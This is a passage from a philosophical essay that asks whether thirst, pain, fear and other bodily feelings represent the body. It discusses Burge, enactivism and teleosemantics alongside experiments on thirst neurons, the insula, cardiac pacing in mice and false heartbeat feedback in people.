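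Tourette syndrome provides some support. Patients usually develop tics before they learn to sense them coming, often as tension in the muscle that is about to move. Kononova suggests that the learning system has misclassified the repeated urge and the tension as a bodily need.

Another of the sketch's examples fits the view less well. A patient with catatonia stood on tiptoe with raised arms for days and denied feeling tired. Kononova uses the case to show that suppressing the body's commands can be dangerous and why people need urges to counteract it. But if people feel suppressed commands as urges, this patient should have had an overwhelming urge to sit down. The illness may also have blocked the urge, but then the case isn't evidence that suppression produces urges.

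The layers explain why sensation, urge and need can occur without one another, which is hard to explain with a single signal. But they also make the final state descriptive again, since it is true or false that the body needs water. The motivation then has to come from the urge, and it is unclear what makes mild nausea motivating when there is no urge to vomit. Kononova adds that these states motivate us by being our needs, but representing a need isn't the same as having one. The theory also seems to imply that newborns and other animals have much simpler states than adult humans, since Kononova suspects these complex representations are unique to humans.

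### When pain and its urgency come apart

Strokes occasionally cause pain asymbolia. Patients with this condition say they feel pain when pricked or burned, and can describe its intensity, but they deny that it is unpleasant. They don't flinch, and often smile or laugh. Bain quotes a typical remark: "It hurts indeed, but I don't really know what that is."

Asymbolia is a serious problem for Klein's original theory, which equates pain with a command and the command with an urge. Bain concedes that asymbolia isn't conclusive evidence against the theory, because the patients might be using the word "pain" for a neutral sensation that used to accompany their pain. Klein's later theory can explain asymbolia more easily, since it allows that the patients still receive the command but no longer accept it. Morphine is weaker evidence against the original theory. Some people with chronic pain say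 that morphine leaves the pain but stops it from bothering them, yet they still flinch at a pinprick, so the drug may only relieve their anxiety about the pain.

Markus Ploner and colleagues described the reverse case in 1999. They used a laser to stimulate a man's skin on the side of his body that a stroke had affected. He found the feeling clearly unpleasant and wanted to avoid it, but denied that it was even slightly painful. None of the usual words for pain fitted, and he could place the feeling only somewhere between his fingertips and his shoulder. He is only one patient, but he lost the feeling's quality and precise location together while the motivation to avoid it remained, which suggests that quality and location belong to a separate, descriptive part of pain.

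These cases support theories with more than one component, but they don't settle whether the sensation in asymbolia describes an injury or is an order that the patient ignores. Researchers could test this by giving these patients a brief burn and a brief pinprick at the same spot on the hand. Both call for pulling the hand away, so on Klein's account they should feel much alike. If the patients could easily tell them apart, the view that the sensation describes what is happening to the skin would be more plausible.

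## The view that bodily regulation and feeling need no representation

Some philosophers deny that thirst has any content, whether a description of a lack of water, a command to drink, or both. Tyler Burge holds that vision represents the world but that pains and tickles, in themselves, represent nothing. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin go further and deny content to any mind that doesn't depend on social practices such as language. Their view is a form of enactivism, which explains minds by what organisms do in their surroundings instead of by models inside their heads. The two views have little else in common, but on either one an animal could regulate its water and feel thirsty without representing its body.

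### Registering and perceiving

Signals from receptors are usually ambiguous. *Pain without inference* (Casser, 2024) gives an example from touch. If you feel pressure on the outer sides of two neighbouring fingers, either one object or two could be causing it. A single object rarely touches both outer sides at once, so the touch system treats the pressure as coming from two objects. This is nearly always right, but if you cross your fingers and touch a pea, it feels like two.

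In *Tradução do original “Origins of Perception”*, a Portuguese translation of a 2009 lecture, Burge (2026) distinguishes registering a stimulus from perceiving an object. A state registers a stimulus if the two covary, whether or not this is useful to the organism. In this sense, plants register light and water pumps register the water level. Burge doesn't mind if people call this representation, but he thinks the word then adds nothing to an explanation in terms of causes, statistics and biological functions.

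Perceiving requires getting from the stimulus at the receptors to something beyond them. Burge thinks perceptual constancy marks this achievement. Constancy is the capacity to represent a thing or property as the same when the stimulation it produces varies greatly, as when a cup looks the same size from near and far. The visual state corresponds to the cup's size rather than to the light reaching the eye, and psychologists explain that state by asking how the visual system represents the size correctly and when it makes errors. Burge proposes, as an empirical conjecture, that a sense is perceptual if and only if it has constancies. As a definition, this would be circular, because a constancy is already a capacity to represent.

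Animals can do some impressive things with registration alone. Salmon return to their spawning streams by following chemicals in the water. In Burge's view, biologists can explain the route by a weighted average of how strongly the chemicals stimulate different receptors, without supposing that anything in the fish is accurate about where the stream is.

Burge says the same about many ants. A foraging ant can run almost straight home because its nervous system keeps a running total of its steps and turns. This total corresponds to the distance and direction of the nest, much as a structural representation would. But if the only inputs are the energy used in each step and the strain on the joints, Burge denies that the total represents distance and direction, because processing can't add a reference to space that the inputs lack. This argument is doubtful, because a whole can refer to something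 that none of its parts refers to, as a phone number picks out a person though no single digit does. Also, if someone moves the ant a few metres before it heads home, it runs the same distance and direction as it would have from its old position and misses the nest, and it's natural to say that the total was wrong about where the nest was.

Burge argues more generally that accuracy is different from usefulness. In an interview, *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* (Burge and Muñoz-Suárez, 2014), he says that the function of a perceptual state is to be accurate, not to achieve a practical result. *Can Emotional Feelings Represent Significant Relations?* (Herzberg, 2019) gives the example of a predator-detection system, which may serve an animal best by raising many false alarms. But Ruth Millikan can accept this example, since her theory already allows for frequent false alarms.

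### Whether any bodily sense has constancy

Pains and tickles fall short of perception because their felt quality doesn't seem to involve any constancy. Sunburn, for instance, makes receptors in the skin more sensitive, so a warm shower hurts. A system with constancy might allow for the change in the receptors, as vision allows for dim light, but the pain system apparently doesn't. (Someone who thinks pain represents a need for protection could answer that burnt skin really does need more of it.)

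Burge thinks that locating a pain, by contrast, often does involve constancies, which come from the sense of where the body's parts are. You can tell that a burn is on your left hand whether the hand is on the table or behind your back, although the signals from your joints differ. He therefore prefers to ask which aspects of a sense are perceptual instead of classifying the whole sense. He also thinks that a felt quality can become part of a representation, as a meaningless sound can become part of a word.

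Casser agrees that pain has no constancies and explains away some apparent evidence that the pain system interprets the body. In the thermal grill illusion, warm and cool bars that are harmless on their own feel painful when touched together. Casser suggests that this is a mistake about temperature, although it looks like one about damage. If you rest your ring and index fingers on something warm and your middle finger on a neutral surface, the neutral surface feels warm too, so the brain evidently combines temperature signals from neighbouring places. When you touch the grill, the brain may greatly overestimate the heat, and this estimate may then trigger pain in the normal way.

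Casser treats phantom limbs similarly. Some amputees feel the missing hand clenched in a painful spasm. When a mirror shows the intact hand where the missing one would be, they may feel the phantom hand relax, and the pain may ease. Larger trials have found no significant pain relief, but if the effect is real, the mirror may change the pain only indirectly, by changing the brain's estimate of the hand's position. This account is a reasonable alternative to saying that the pain itself represents damage. However, it makes the pain depend on representations of temperature or posture, so it offers little support for explaining feelings without any representations.

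Interoception is harder to assess. Burge remarks that the taste of salt needs no constancy because what happens on the tongue corresponds so directly to the salt in the food. The same presumably applies to neurons that respond to salt in the blood. Oddly, this implies that the more directly a receptor is in contact with something, the weaker the case that it represents that thing. The case would be stronger for a phone's battery gauge than for the neurons, because the gauge has to estimate the charge from a voltage that also varies with temperature and load.

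Burge could accept this consequence, since on his view representation is needed only where a gap separates the receptor from what it measures. Some bodily quantities have such a gap. Suppose a temperature sensor in the neck gives the same reading for a feverish person in a cold wind and a healthy person beside a fire. If the brain used signals from the skin to work out the right core temperature in each case, this would resemble the way vision allows for lighting. Averaging the two signals, even weighted by reliability, wouldn't be enough, because Burge regards weighted averaging as typical of senses that only register. So the arithmetic of interoceptive inference doesn't by itself meet his standard for representation, though a model of how the skin and the core affect each other might.

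The standard is also unclear. All senses filter out noise and tolerate some variation. Burge says that this isn't constancy, but he declines to explain the difference in other terms. Schulte (2021), in *The nature of perceptual constancies*, finds the standard definitions inadequate. Without a better definition, it is hard to say whether a borderline case such as core temperature qualifies.

Dellantonio defends the opposite view, that sensing the inside of the body is as much perception as sensing the outside world, partly by comparing it with smell. People notice both smells and bodily states mainly when the signal is strong or changes, and they can make out more detail by paying attention. These similarities are real, but they don't count against Burge's view, because he thinks smell is mostly registration too.

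### Fear without a picture of danger

Jesse Prinz argued in 2004 that an emotional feeling registers a change in the body but represents something else. If you see a large snake moving quickly towards you, your heart races and your muscles tense before you have had time to judge the situation, and you feel these changes as fear. Prinz holds that the fear represents danger, just as sadness represents loss. He follows Dretske in holding that a state represents what evolution or learning set it up to respond to. He thinks fear must have been set up to respond to danger, because representing danger would be useful and representing a racing heart would not.

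This differs from Damasio's account, on which feelings portray the body. Prinz's argument from usefulness is plausible for fear, but it has the opposite result for thirst, because there it is useful to represent the body's condition. The argument also assumes that the feeling represents something, and Herzberg objects that Prinz never establishes this. Prinz counts a state as a perception if it occurs in a system dedicated to sensory input, arises in response to a stimulus and is systematically linked to its cause. The salmon's sense of smell meets all these conditions, so on Burge's view they can't be enough for representation. Fear might be useful because it makes people run, even if it represents nothing.

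Prinz compares fear to seeing a dog. The visual system responds to the dog's appearance and thereby detects an animal with a dog's genome. Herzberg replies that nobody sees the genome, so the comparison gives no reason to think anyone feels the danger. At most, the feeling would be connected to danger as a name is to its bearer, through a chain of causes and a role in a larger system.

Danger is also a relation between a threat and someone it threatens, and Herzberg argues that we can't perceive a relation without perceiving at least one of the things related. You can't see that one thing is behind another if you see neither of them. If you feel only your racing heart, you perceive neither the snake nor yourself as its target. This is a good objection to the claim that fear is a perception of danger, but a signal can represent a relation without being a perception of it. When a rabbit thumps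 the ground, the other rabbits don't need a description of the fox or of themselves, because they learn enough from when and where they hear the thump.

Herzberg himself proposes that people represent danger by applying the concept of fear to what they feel. The concept relates a feeling, a threat and someone who is threatened. In the snake example, the person identifies the threat by sight. When a parent hears that a child is in danger, the parent has the feeling but the child is the one threatened. Young children and many animals may lack the concept, in which case they would feel fear without representing danger.

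A similar account fits the aircrew who learned in an altitude chamber to recognise their own symptoms of hypoxia. Their sensations needn't have been about oxygen before the training, but afterwards the same sensations could lead them to a true or false belief about it. Herzberg's view is also compatible with Damasio's maps. The brain's first response to a bodily change may be only registration, and it is an empirical question whether a later stage that combines many such responses perceives the body's overall condition.

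### The hard problem of content

Hutto and Myin's argument doesn't depend on the details of any particular sense. They ask how a natural process could give a state content at all, and call this the hard problem of content. (It isn't the hard problem of consciousness.) Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, quote the argument at length. It can be set out as follows:

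1. A state has content only if it can be true or false and presents its object in some particular way.
2. Covariation doesn't give a state content. The rings in a tree trunk covary with the tree's age, but they are neither true nor false.
3. Basic minds, those that don't depend on social practices, have only states that covary with things and that natural selection favoured for guiding behaviour.
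4. A state can guide behaviour without saying how things are, so this function doesn't supply the missing content.
5. Therefore, basic minds have no content.

Hutto and Myin think that basic minds are directed at the world. They accept that a frog's visual state, for example, is directed at flies and has a function it can fail to perform. They deny only that the state is false when the frog snaps at a shadow. On this view, a dog's thirst would be directed at water and could malfunction, but it wouldn't be true or false. A person's belief that they are dehydrated can be true or false, because people have learned practices of making and correcting claims.

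Mann and Pain accept the point about covariation but reject the claim that basic minds have nothing more to draw on. Tree rings correspond to years because of how trees grow, and nothing has to use them. In Millikan's theory, by contrast, the part of a system that sends a signal and the part that uses it evolved together, and this determines what the signal is supposed to correspond to. The signal is true if the world is that way. If a drinking neuron fires at random just when the animal needs water, Millikan can say that the signal is true by accident. Covariation can't account for this, because it is a relation between types of event and doesn't determine whether a particular signal is correct.

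This reply defends Millikan's theory but not every theory that appeals to function. Mann and Pain concede that Dretske and Neander try to derive content from covariation and function, and they leave it to Neander to defend that approach. So if Damasio said that his body maps have content because of what they are for, it would matter which version of the theory he used.

John Haugeland had a different reason for doubting that biology can supply truth. He imagined birds that avoid yellow butterflies because most of the poisonous ones are yellow. The birds also avoid butterflies with red and green stripes, although these are generally safe to eat. Haugeland argued that the species can't be mistaking the stripes for yellow, because only the birds' normal response makes yellow the target, and that response includes the stripes. At most, their colour vision has a design limitation.

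We could say the same about people's failure to notice hypoxia, which is normal for the species. But Millikan has a good answer in the birds' case, which is that avoiding butterflies helped the birds when the butterflies were poisonous. The signal is therefore about poison, and it is false of a harmless striped butterfly even if every bird makes the same mistake. Mann and Pain instead reply that Haugeland requires agents to be committed to objects behaving consistently, but doesn't show that this commitment can't be a matter of function.

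### Whether content needs a way of presenting things

The argument's other requirement is that a state with content must present its object in a particular way. Mann and Pain give the example of Fred, who is only mildly interested when he reads that Mark Twain has died, but is upset when a grocer later tells him that his neighbour Sam Clemens has died. Fred doesn't know that Twain and Clemens were the same man. His two beliefs are true in the same circumstances, so truth alone doesn't explain why only one of them upset him. Many philosophers conclude that the beliefs differ in how they present the man.

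Mann and Pain follow Millikan in explaining the difference between Fred's beliefs by their vehicles instead of their content. Fred has two mental files on one man, and only one is connected to his memories of his neighbour. If this explanation is right, Hutto and Myin can't require every state with content to have a way of presenting its object. The explanation is controversial, but even without it, the requirement is hard to justify for thirst. Thirst could lack some features of a belief and still have truth conditions.

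### Feeling as part of staying alive

Enactivists also have a positive account of feeling. A living thing has to keep rebuilding itself, and a bacterium that can't take in nutrients eventually falls apart. Things can therefore be good or bad for a bacterium in a way that nothing is good or bad for a torch. Thomas Fuchs, a psychiatrist and philosopher at Heidelberg, thinks the most basic feeling is that of being alive, which arises from the whole organism's regulation of itself. In his view, the brain takes part in this regulation but doesn't produce the feeling by representing the body. On such an account, hunger is a state the organism lives through rather than a representation of its condition.

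This view is close to Damasio's later view that feelings are hybrids of body and nervous system, but without his claim that they also represent the body. It easily explains the pilot's euphoria as a change in how it feels to be the pilot, rather than a false representation of the pilot's health.

Phantom pain is more difficult, because the hand that hurts is no longer part of the organism. An enactivist can say that the rest of the body and the brain still work in ways that developed when the hand was there. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the pain seems to be in a clenched hand. This is easier to explain if the brain has an inaccurate representation of the hand.

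Self-maintenance also can't be enough for feeling. People in dreamless sleep still regulate their blood chemistry without feeling anything. Plants maintain themselves too, and Antonio and Hanna Damasio argue that there is no good reason to think they feel. An enactivist could say that feeling requires a nervous system that is active in the right way, but then most of the explanation would have to come from an account of that activity.

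The account of feeling is also independent of Hutto and Myin's argument about content. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) sorts theories of consciousness by which level of description is critical according to each. The levels run from behaviour and computation, through a system's causal structure, to the living organism and then the organism together with its environment. Someone could think that feeling depends on the living organism and still hold that thirst represents a lack of water, or could deny that thirst has content and think that feeling depends only on computation.

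### Disagreements about words and about causes

Mann and Pain worry that much of their dispute with Hutto and Myin is verbal, and for simple signals this seems right. Suppose a drip of mannitol makes a neuron fire and the animal drinks, though its body isn't short of water. Millikan would say that the signal was false, while Hutto and Myin would say that it occurred outside the conditions in which it helps. They agree about what made the neuron fire, why animals have such neurons and why drinking did no good this time, so their descriptions lead to the same predictions. Mann and Pain think the requirement about ways of presenting things makes the dispute substantive. It does for beliefs like Fred's, but it makes no difference to what the thirsty animal will do.

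Burge's disagreement with Millikan is partly about the word "representation" too, since he allows that registration is representation in a loose sense. But he also claims that accuracy helps to explain what some systems do and not others. Researchers could test this for a bodily sense by changing the signal at the receptors while keeping the bodily condition the same. If the brain's response followed the condition, and went wrong exactly when its usual assumptions failed, we would have a reason to explain it as we explain vision. If it followed the signal, registration would be enough to explain it. Watt's governor shows that useful regulation is possible either way.

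Experiments could also help settle whether feeling depends on the brain's estimate of the body or on the body's actual condition. If it depends on the estimate, changing the estimate should change what a person feels even when the rest of the body stays the same. Fuchs could accept some effect of this kind, because the brain is part of the organism. But the more of a feeling researchers could produce by changing the estimate alone, the less they would need the rest of the body to explain it.

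## Experiments that separate the brain's signal from the body's state

A thirsty mouse has concentrated blood, active thirst neurons and an urge to drink. When all three occur together, nobody can tell whether the neurons represent the state of the blood, direct the mouse to drink or merely pass on a chemical disturbance. Neuroscientists can now separate the three by recording and controlling chosen cells in a living animal. They can do something similar in people by giving them false information about their bodies.

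### Thirst neurons and the first lick

Zimmerman, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Thirst neurons anticipate the homeostatic consequences of eating and drinking*, recorded from neurons in the subfornical organ, which monitors the blood. They gave mice a gene for a protein that glows when neurons are active, and measured the glow through an optical fibre. Most of the recordings came from five mice. The neurons became more active after an injection of strong salt solution or equally concentrated mannitol, so they respond to concentrated blood and not to salt in particular. They also became active when the researchers lowered the volume or pressure of the blood, an effect that depends on the hormone angiotensin.

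The real population of neurons responds to lost blood as well as to concentrated blood, unlike the simplified neuron that Neander and Millikan disagreed about. Drinking helps with both conditions, which fits Millikan's answer, that the signal is about the need for water, somewhat better than the answer that it is about salt. But the fibre measures many neurons at once, so individual neurons may still specialise in one condition or the other.

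After a night without water, the neurons were very active. When the mice got water, activity began to fall at the first lick and stopped falling whenever they paused. It returned to normal within minutes, when the mice stopped drinking. But blood samples from groups of four to nine mice were just as concentrated five minutes after drinking began as before.

The neurons also control drinking. When Zimmerman and colleagues silenced them with light, dehydrated mice did not drink until about two minutes after the light went off. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* reports that mice licked 508 times on average when their thirst neurons were switched on, compared with 3 times for controls. Such stimulation makes mice drink even when they have already had all the water they want. An hour of stimulation before water became available had no effect on later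 drinking, so the neurons have to be active while water is available.

The signal can also change when the body's need for water hasn't fallen. Zimmerman and colleagues put cold, dry metal in the mouths of thirsty mice, and the neurons became less active, as if water had arrived. Metal at room temperature had no such effect. Concentrated salt water reduced the neurons' activity as quickly as fresh water did, but the activity rose again after about a minute, possibly because of a sensor in the gullet or stomach.

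Millikan could call these misrepresentations of the need for water, and Klein could say that the body's order to drink ended too soon. As with the mannitol drip, Hutto and Myin could describe the same events without calling anything false. The recordings don't support any of these descriptions over the others.

### What anticipation proves

Zimmerman and colleagues write that the neurons predict how eating and drinking will alter the body's fluids. This is true in the sense that the neurons' activity changes before the blood does, but the experiment doesn't establish that the mouse has a model of its own digestion. A fixed connection might be enough to produce the early change, as with Conant and Ashby's cow.

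The connection in this case would run from the mouth to the thirst neurons. If a night without water raises the neurons' activity by 60 units and each lick lowers it by 0.1, the mouse will stop after 600 licks. A more dehydrated mouse that starts at 90 units will stop after 900. Both drink roughly what they need, but the mechanism only subtracts and contains nothing that corresponds to the stomach or the blood.

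The effect of temperature gives some support to this simpler explanation. Cold water lowered the neurons' activity much more per lick than warm water did, although a mouse needs the same amount of either. This is what we would expect from a mechanism that relies on cooling in the mouth. The result is also compatible with a model, because cooling is normally good evidence of water and any estimate can go wrong when the evidence is misleading, but that compatibility doesn't show that a model is involved.

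The response is at least more selective than a general expectation of water. The neurons did not respond to water that the mice could see but not reach, to cues the mice had learned to associate with water, or to several hundred licks at an empty bottle. A response to the learned cues wouldn't have proved that there was a model either. Pavlov's dogs salivated at a sound before food arrived, and a learned link between the sound and salivation is enough to explain that.

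Similar early responses occur in other cells, and more than one laboratory has found them. Zimmerman and colleagues found that eating dry food activates the thirst neurons from the start of a meal, and that their activity levels off within 15 minutes, before the blood becomes more concentrated. Kim, Madara and colleagues (2021), in *Neural basis for regulation of vasopressin secretion by anticipated disturbances in osmolality*, studied the neurons that release vasopressin, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain water. Drinking rapidly suppresses these neurons and eating rapidly stimulates them. According to Yang, Wang and Oka (2021), in *Predicting changes in osmolality*, two separate circuits produce these early responses. Separate circuits for separate jobs look more like a set of useful connections than a single model that they all use.

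### Hunger and thirst in the insula

Patient B could feel hunger and thirst without an insula, but the insula is a better place to look for a model. In *Estimation of Current and Future Physiological States in Insular Cortex*, Livneh, Sugden and colleagues (2020) imaged insular neurons while hungry or thirsty mice ate or drank until their bodies returned to normal. The neurons' background activity followed the body's gradual recovery rather than changes in the mice's behavior.

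They then switched on hunger neurons or thirst neurons in mice that had already eaten or drunk enough. The mice went back to seeking food or water when they saw the relevant cue, but the background activity in the insula, which tracks the body's condition, still had the pattern of a sated animal.

The mice sought water while the insula's activity was normal for an animal that needed none, which is a problem for anyone who thinks that every signal about thirst is an order to drink. Klein need not hold that view, and can identify the order with the activity of the thirst neurons. The result fits Kononova's proposal that the brain handles bodily events and urges separately, but it would also be expected if the insula's activity merely covaried with the state of the stomach and blood. On most of the theories considered so far, that activity is a representation only if it guides something, and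 in this experiment the mice sought water despite it.

There is some preliminary evidence that the brain's signal guides behaviour. *Causal role of insular cortex neuronal activity patterns*, a 2026 conference abstract, reports that stimulating the insula in patterns like those of its natural activity changed how quickly mice became sated.

Livneh and colleagues also found that when a hungry or thirsty mouse saw a cue for food or water, activity in its insula briefly shifted towards the pattern seen later, once the mouse was sated. In sated mice with artificial hunger or thirst, the cue shifted the activity past the sated pattern. They conclude that the insula computes a prediction of the body's future state by combining signals about the body's present state with signals from the amygdala about food or water to come.

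A model would explain both shifts, because a meal makes a hungry animal full and a full animal fuller. A learned response that always pushes activity the same distance in the same direction would also explain them. It would move activity from the hungry pattern to near the sated pattern, and from the sated pattern to beyond it.

Researchers could separate these explanations by teaching mice that a tone predicts a certain drink, then making the drink salty and letting the mice taste it without the tone. A mouse with a model could combine the two facts, so the tone should no longer shift its insula towards satiety, even the first time it is played again. If the mouse had only a learned response to the tone, that response would persist until the mouse had experienced the tone and the salty drink together.

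Litvak, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Insular cortex predictions regulate glucose homeostasis*, found a short burst of activity in the insula just before a meal starts and showed that it is essential for anticipatory insulin release. Without the burst, the body also regulated glucose and fat less well after the meal. This is stronger evidence than a recording alone, because it identifies a response that depends on the signal before the food has had any effect. But the burst might only trigger insulin release, with no content about the future. The case that it is a forecast would be stronger if the burst differed depending on whether the animal expected a sugary or a fatty meal, and the insulin differed to match.

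A brain signal that changes before one part of the body does may be responding to a change in another part. According to *Cortical circuits linking peripheral inflammation to affective states*, drugs that block TNF, a chemical messenger of inflammation, change insular activity in people with arthritis before they reduce the inflammation in the joints. The insula is more plausibly responding to an early change in TNF, or in the nerve signals that TNF causes, than predicting recovery.

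### A map of the organs

Mice have a brainstem map that fits Damasio's definition of a body map almost literally. Ran, Boettcher and colleagues (2022), in *A brainstem map for visceral sensations*, recorded about 2,800 neurons at a time in the nucleus of the solitary tract, where the vagus nerve delivers most of its signals. They inflated small balloons in the mouths, stomachs and intestines of anaesthetised mice, and ran water through the larynx. Of the 1,133 neurons that responded across six mice, 89.8% responded to only one organ. The neurons for organs nearer the head were further forward and further to the side.

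The map is organised by organ, not by distance. When the researchers stretched the stomach and the first part of the intestine at points only about 3 millimetres apart, clearly separate groups of neurons responded. Points 40 to 90 millimetres apart within the intestine activated largely overlapping groups.

The map's layout alone doesn't make it a representation. The mice were unconscious and performed no task, so the experiment couldn't show whether the brain uses the arrangement. Ran and colleagues suggest that grouping similar neurons saves wiring, which could explain the map even if nothing in the brain used its resemblance to the body.

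Ran and colleagues did disturb the map, using a drug that blocks inhibition between neurons. Many of the neurons then responded to several organs, and the average correlation between responses to different organs rose from −0.12 to 0.42. The mice also breathed more slowly, and Ran and colleagues wonder whether misdirected signals had reached the circuits that control breathing. If so, the signals' effects depend on which organ they seem to come from. But the drug could slow breathing in other ways. And a telephone exchange with crossed wires sends calls to the wrong people without representing anyone, so misdirected signals wouldn't show that the brain represents the organs.

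The neurons for the larynx fit the command view surprisingly well. Most of them responded to water, strong salt solution and acid, which are very different threats but all trigger reflexes that protect the airway. As in Martínez and Klein's signalling game, someone who knew only that the neurons were firing could predict the response better than the cause. The signal could still be descriptive, though, if it means that something is in the airway that shouldn't be there.

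### Making a mouse's heart race

If feelings come from sensing the body, as William James proposed, a racing heart should make an animal more afraid. This is hard to test with drugs, because those that speed up the heart usually act on the brain and other organs too. Hsueh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Cardiogenic control of affective behavioural state*, avoided this problem by putting a light-sensitive protein into the heart muscle of mice. A small lamp on a vest shone light through the skin to make the heart beat at 900 beats per minute, for half a second in every two seconds.

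The mice did not seem to dislike the pacing itself. Those with paced hearts (16 mice per group) spent as much time on the side of a box where the pacing happened as on the other side. But in a raised maze with two walled arms and two exposed ones, they spent less time in the exposed arms than controls did. Pacing at 660 beats per minute, within the normal range, made no difference, so external control of the rhythm alone did not cause the effect.

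In another test, two groups of eight thirsty mice pressed a lever for water. As long as pressing was safe, pacing had no effect. When one press in ten gave a mild shock instead of water, the control mice behaved much as before, but the paced mice slowed down and three of the eight never finished the session. Control mice became this cautious only when the researchers raised the proportion of shocks to 30%.

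Pacing also increased activity in the posterior insula. Hsueh and colleagues used a second light to inhibit this region while the heart was still racing. All six mice then completed their 50 lever presses despite the shocks, compared with one of six controls. The six mice still pressed more slowly than when there was no risk. Inhibiting part of the prefrontal cortex had no such effect. Inhibiting the insula didn't make mice bolder when their hearts were beating normally, so it wasn't simply calming them.

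These results favour James's and Damasio's accounts over the view that a racing heart is only a consequence of fear. They don't show that the mice felt afraid. Patient B could feel apprehensive without an insula, so the human brain must have other ways to produce that feeling.

Interoceptive inference predicts that the effect of a racing heart will depend on the setting. Suppose a mouse's brain puts the chance of danger at 0.1% in a familiar box and 20% on an exposed arm, and a fast heartbeat is three times as likely in danger as in safety. By Bayes' rule, a racing heart raises the chance of danger to only 0.3% in the box but to 43% on the arm. The mouse should therefore ignore its heart in the box and retreat from the exposed arm.

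Signals from the heart could produce the same pattern by amplifying the brain's response to whatever threat is present, since they would then have little effect where there is hardly any threat. This explanation is physiologically plausible because pacing activated a brainstem region involved in arousal and stress. Inhibiting the insula doesn't rule it out, because that would stop the effect even if the insula only relayed the amplifying signals.

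The experiment also doesn't provide a clear case of error, because the hearts really were racing and a signal about heart rate would have been accurate. There was a mistake only if fear represents danger, as Prinz holds. Even then, it is doubtful that there was a mistake in the lever task, because the shocks were real.

### False heartbeats

Researchers can change what people believe about their heart rate without changing the heart rate itself. In *An interoceptive illusion of effort induced by false heart-rate feedback*, Iodice, Porciello and colleagues (2019) asked 18 people to ride an exercise bike at five workloads from 60 to 115 watts. While riding, the participants listened through headphones to recordings of their own hearts from an earlier session at the same workload, a harder one or an easier one. They rated their effort after each ride.

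The faster heartbeats raised the ratings at four of the five workloads. At the lightest workload, the increase narrowly missed statistical significance. Slower heartbeats did not reliably change the ratings at any workload. The participants' real heart rates did not differ between conditions, and none of them reported noticing the deception.

This looks like a misrepresentation of the body, since people judged the work to be harder although their legs and heart were doing the same amount. Interoceptive inference predicts this kind of result. It is awkward for Fuchs because people's reports changed without any change in the body that the researchers measured.

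But the simplest version of interoceptive inference also predicts that slow heartbeat sounds will make effort seem lighter. In a precision-weighted average, a sound 20 beats too slow should lower the estimate as much as a sound 20 beats too fast raises it. Iodice and colleagues expected slow sounds to have a weaker effect, because underestimating exertion is dangerous. This is sensible, but it adds the consequences of error to a theory about evidence. The asymmetry fits easily with Millikan's theory, which allows for frequent false alarms, and with the view that a feeling of effort is an order to ease off.

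A simpler explanation is that the feeling didn't change. People who hear their heart pounding may reason that they must be working hard, and so give a higher rating. *Influences of heart rate feedback and autistic traits on affective mindreading* gives some support to this idea. With accelerated heart-rate feedback, participants in a gambling task rated their partner's mood as more negative, but they seem not to have used the feedback when rating their own. So people can draw conclusions from a heartbeat without it changing how they rate their own mood.

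The closest thing to a replication is a study of pain. In *Exposure to false cardiac feedback alters pain perception and anticipatory cardiac frequency*, Parrotta, Bach and colleagues (2026) played heartbeats to 34 people for a minute before giving them an electric shock. The participants believed they were hearing their own hearts. They rated the shocks as more intense and more unpleasant after fast heartbeats than after slow ones. For intensity, the average difference was 0.57 of its standard deviation across participants, a moderate effect. As in the cycling study, the difference came mostly from the fast heartbeats, and ratings after slow heartbeats were close to those after accurate ones.

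In a second experiment, 29 other people heard a sound that had nothing to do with the heart, at the same range of speeds. Fast and slow sounds produced no detectable difference. This suggests that the sound's meaning matters, not just its tempo, but the evidence is thin. When Parrotta and colleagues compared the two experiments directly, the difference between them was barely significant for intensity (p = 0.044) and not significant for unpleasantness (p = 0.098).

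The participants' own hearts slowed slightly when they heard fast heartbeats. Parrotta and colleagues had predicted this, because people's hearts tend to slow when they are waiting for something painful, and they point out that general excitement would have sped them up. This is a good argument against excitement as the explanation, but weaker support for interoceptive inference, since a brain that enforced its belief in a fast heartbeat would also have made the heart speed up. The theory can explain either result, depending on which expectation the brain is supposed to enforce.

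Misleading information about effort can be visual as well as the sound of a heartbeat. In *What I see and what I feel*, 20 people cycled through virtual hills while the resistance of the pedals stayed the same. According to a review, *Predictive Processing in Sport and Exercise Science*, the influence of the hills depended on how well each person could detect signals from inside the body. Precision weighting predicts this, since people with poorer bodily signals should rely more on what they see. Iodice and colleagues had looked for a similar relationship using questionnaires about bodily awareness and did not find one. However, questionnaires may be a poor measure of how well people detect such signals, and their 18 participants were too few to settle the matter.

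### The experiment that is missing

In these experiments, researchers changed a signal's cause, strength or route through the brain, or gave people new information from outside. None of the experiments kept a bodily signal physically the same while changing only what it indicated. Someone who doubts that such signals have content can therefore attribute each result to the signal's physical effects.

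Drug experiments come closest to separating the brain's signal from the body's state. In *The Use of Internal States to Guide Behavior* (2025), Puaud, Joshi and colleagues trained male rats to use a drug-induced internal state to guide their behavior, and found that the anterior insula was engaged when they did so. A drug state doesn't naturally indicate which response will be rewarded, so the rats must have learned the connection. The next step would be to give the same dose to two groups of rats for which the state had indicated different things.

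Researchers could control the signal more tightly by using light to activate neurons. They would choose neurons in a bodily pathway that do not already drive eating or drinking, and produce an identical burst of activity in two groups of mice. The burst would regularly come before a shortage of water in one group and before a shortage of salt in the other. The mice would have nothing to eat or drink during this training, so they couldn't learn to go to a particular bottle after the burst. Later, when the mice were short of neither water nor salt, the researchers would produce the burst again and offer fresh water and salty water together for the first time.

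If both groups made the same choice, the physical properties of the burst would be enough to explain it. If the first group preferred fresh water and the second salty water, the difference would have to come from what the burst had indicated during training. The researchers would also need to record the neurons during the final test, to check that training hadn't made the burst stronger in one group.

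A sceptic could say that the mice chose as they did because training had connected the burst to thirst in one group and to salt appetite in the other. That would be true, because mice with identical brains in identical surroundings would behave identically. Dretske would reply that the connections formed as they did because of what the burst indicated. To show that the mice had more than a new connection, researchers could change the value of what the burst predicts, for example by letting the mice learn separately that a salty meal always follows a shortage of salt. Mice that still rushed to the salty water after the burst would probably have learned only an urge, while mice that left it alone would have used the burst as information about what was coming.

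## Whether explaining representation would explain feeling

Suppose the experiment with the two groups of mice worked, and everyone agreed that the same burst of activity represented a coming shortage of water in one group and of salt in the other. It would still be unclear whether the burst felt like anything to the mice. According to the philosopher David Chalmers, more discoveries of the same kind wouldn't settle this.

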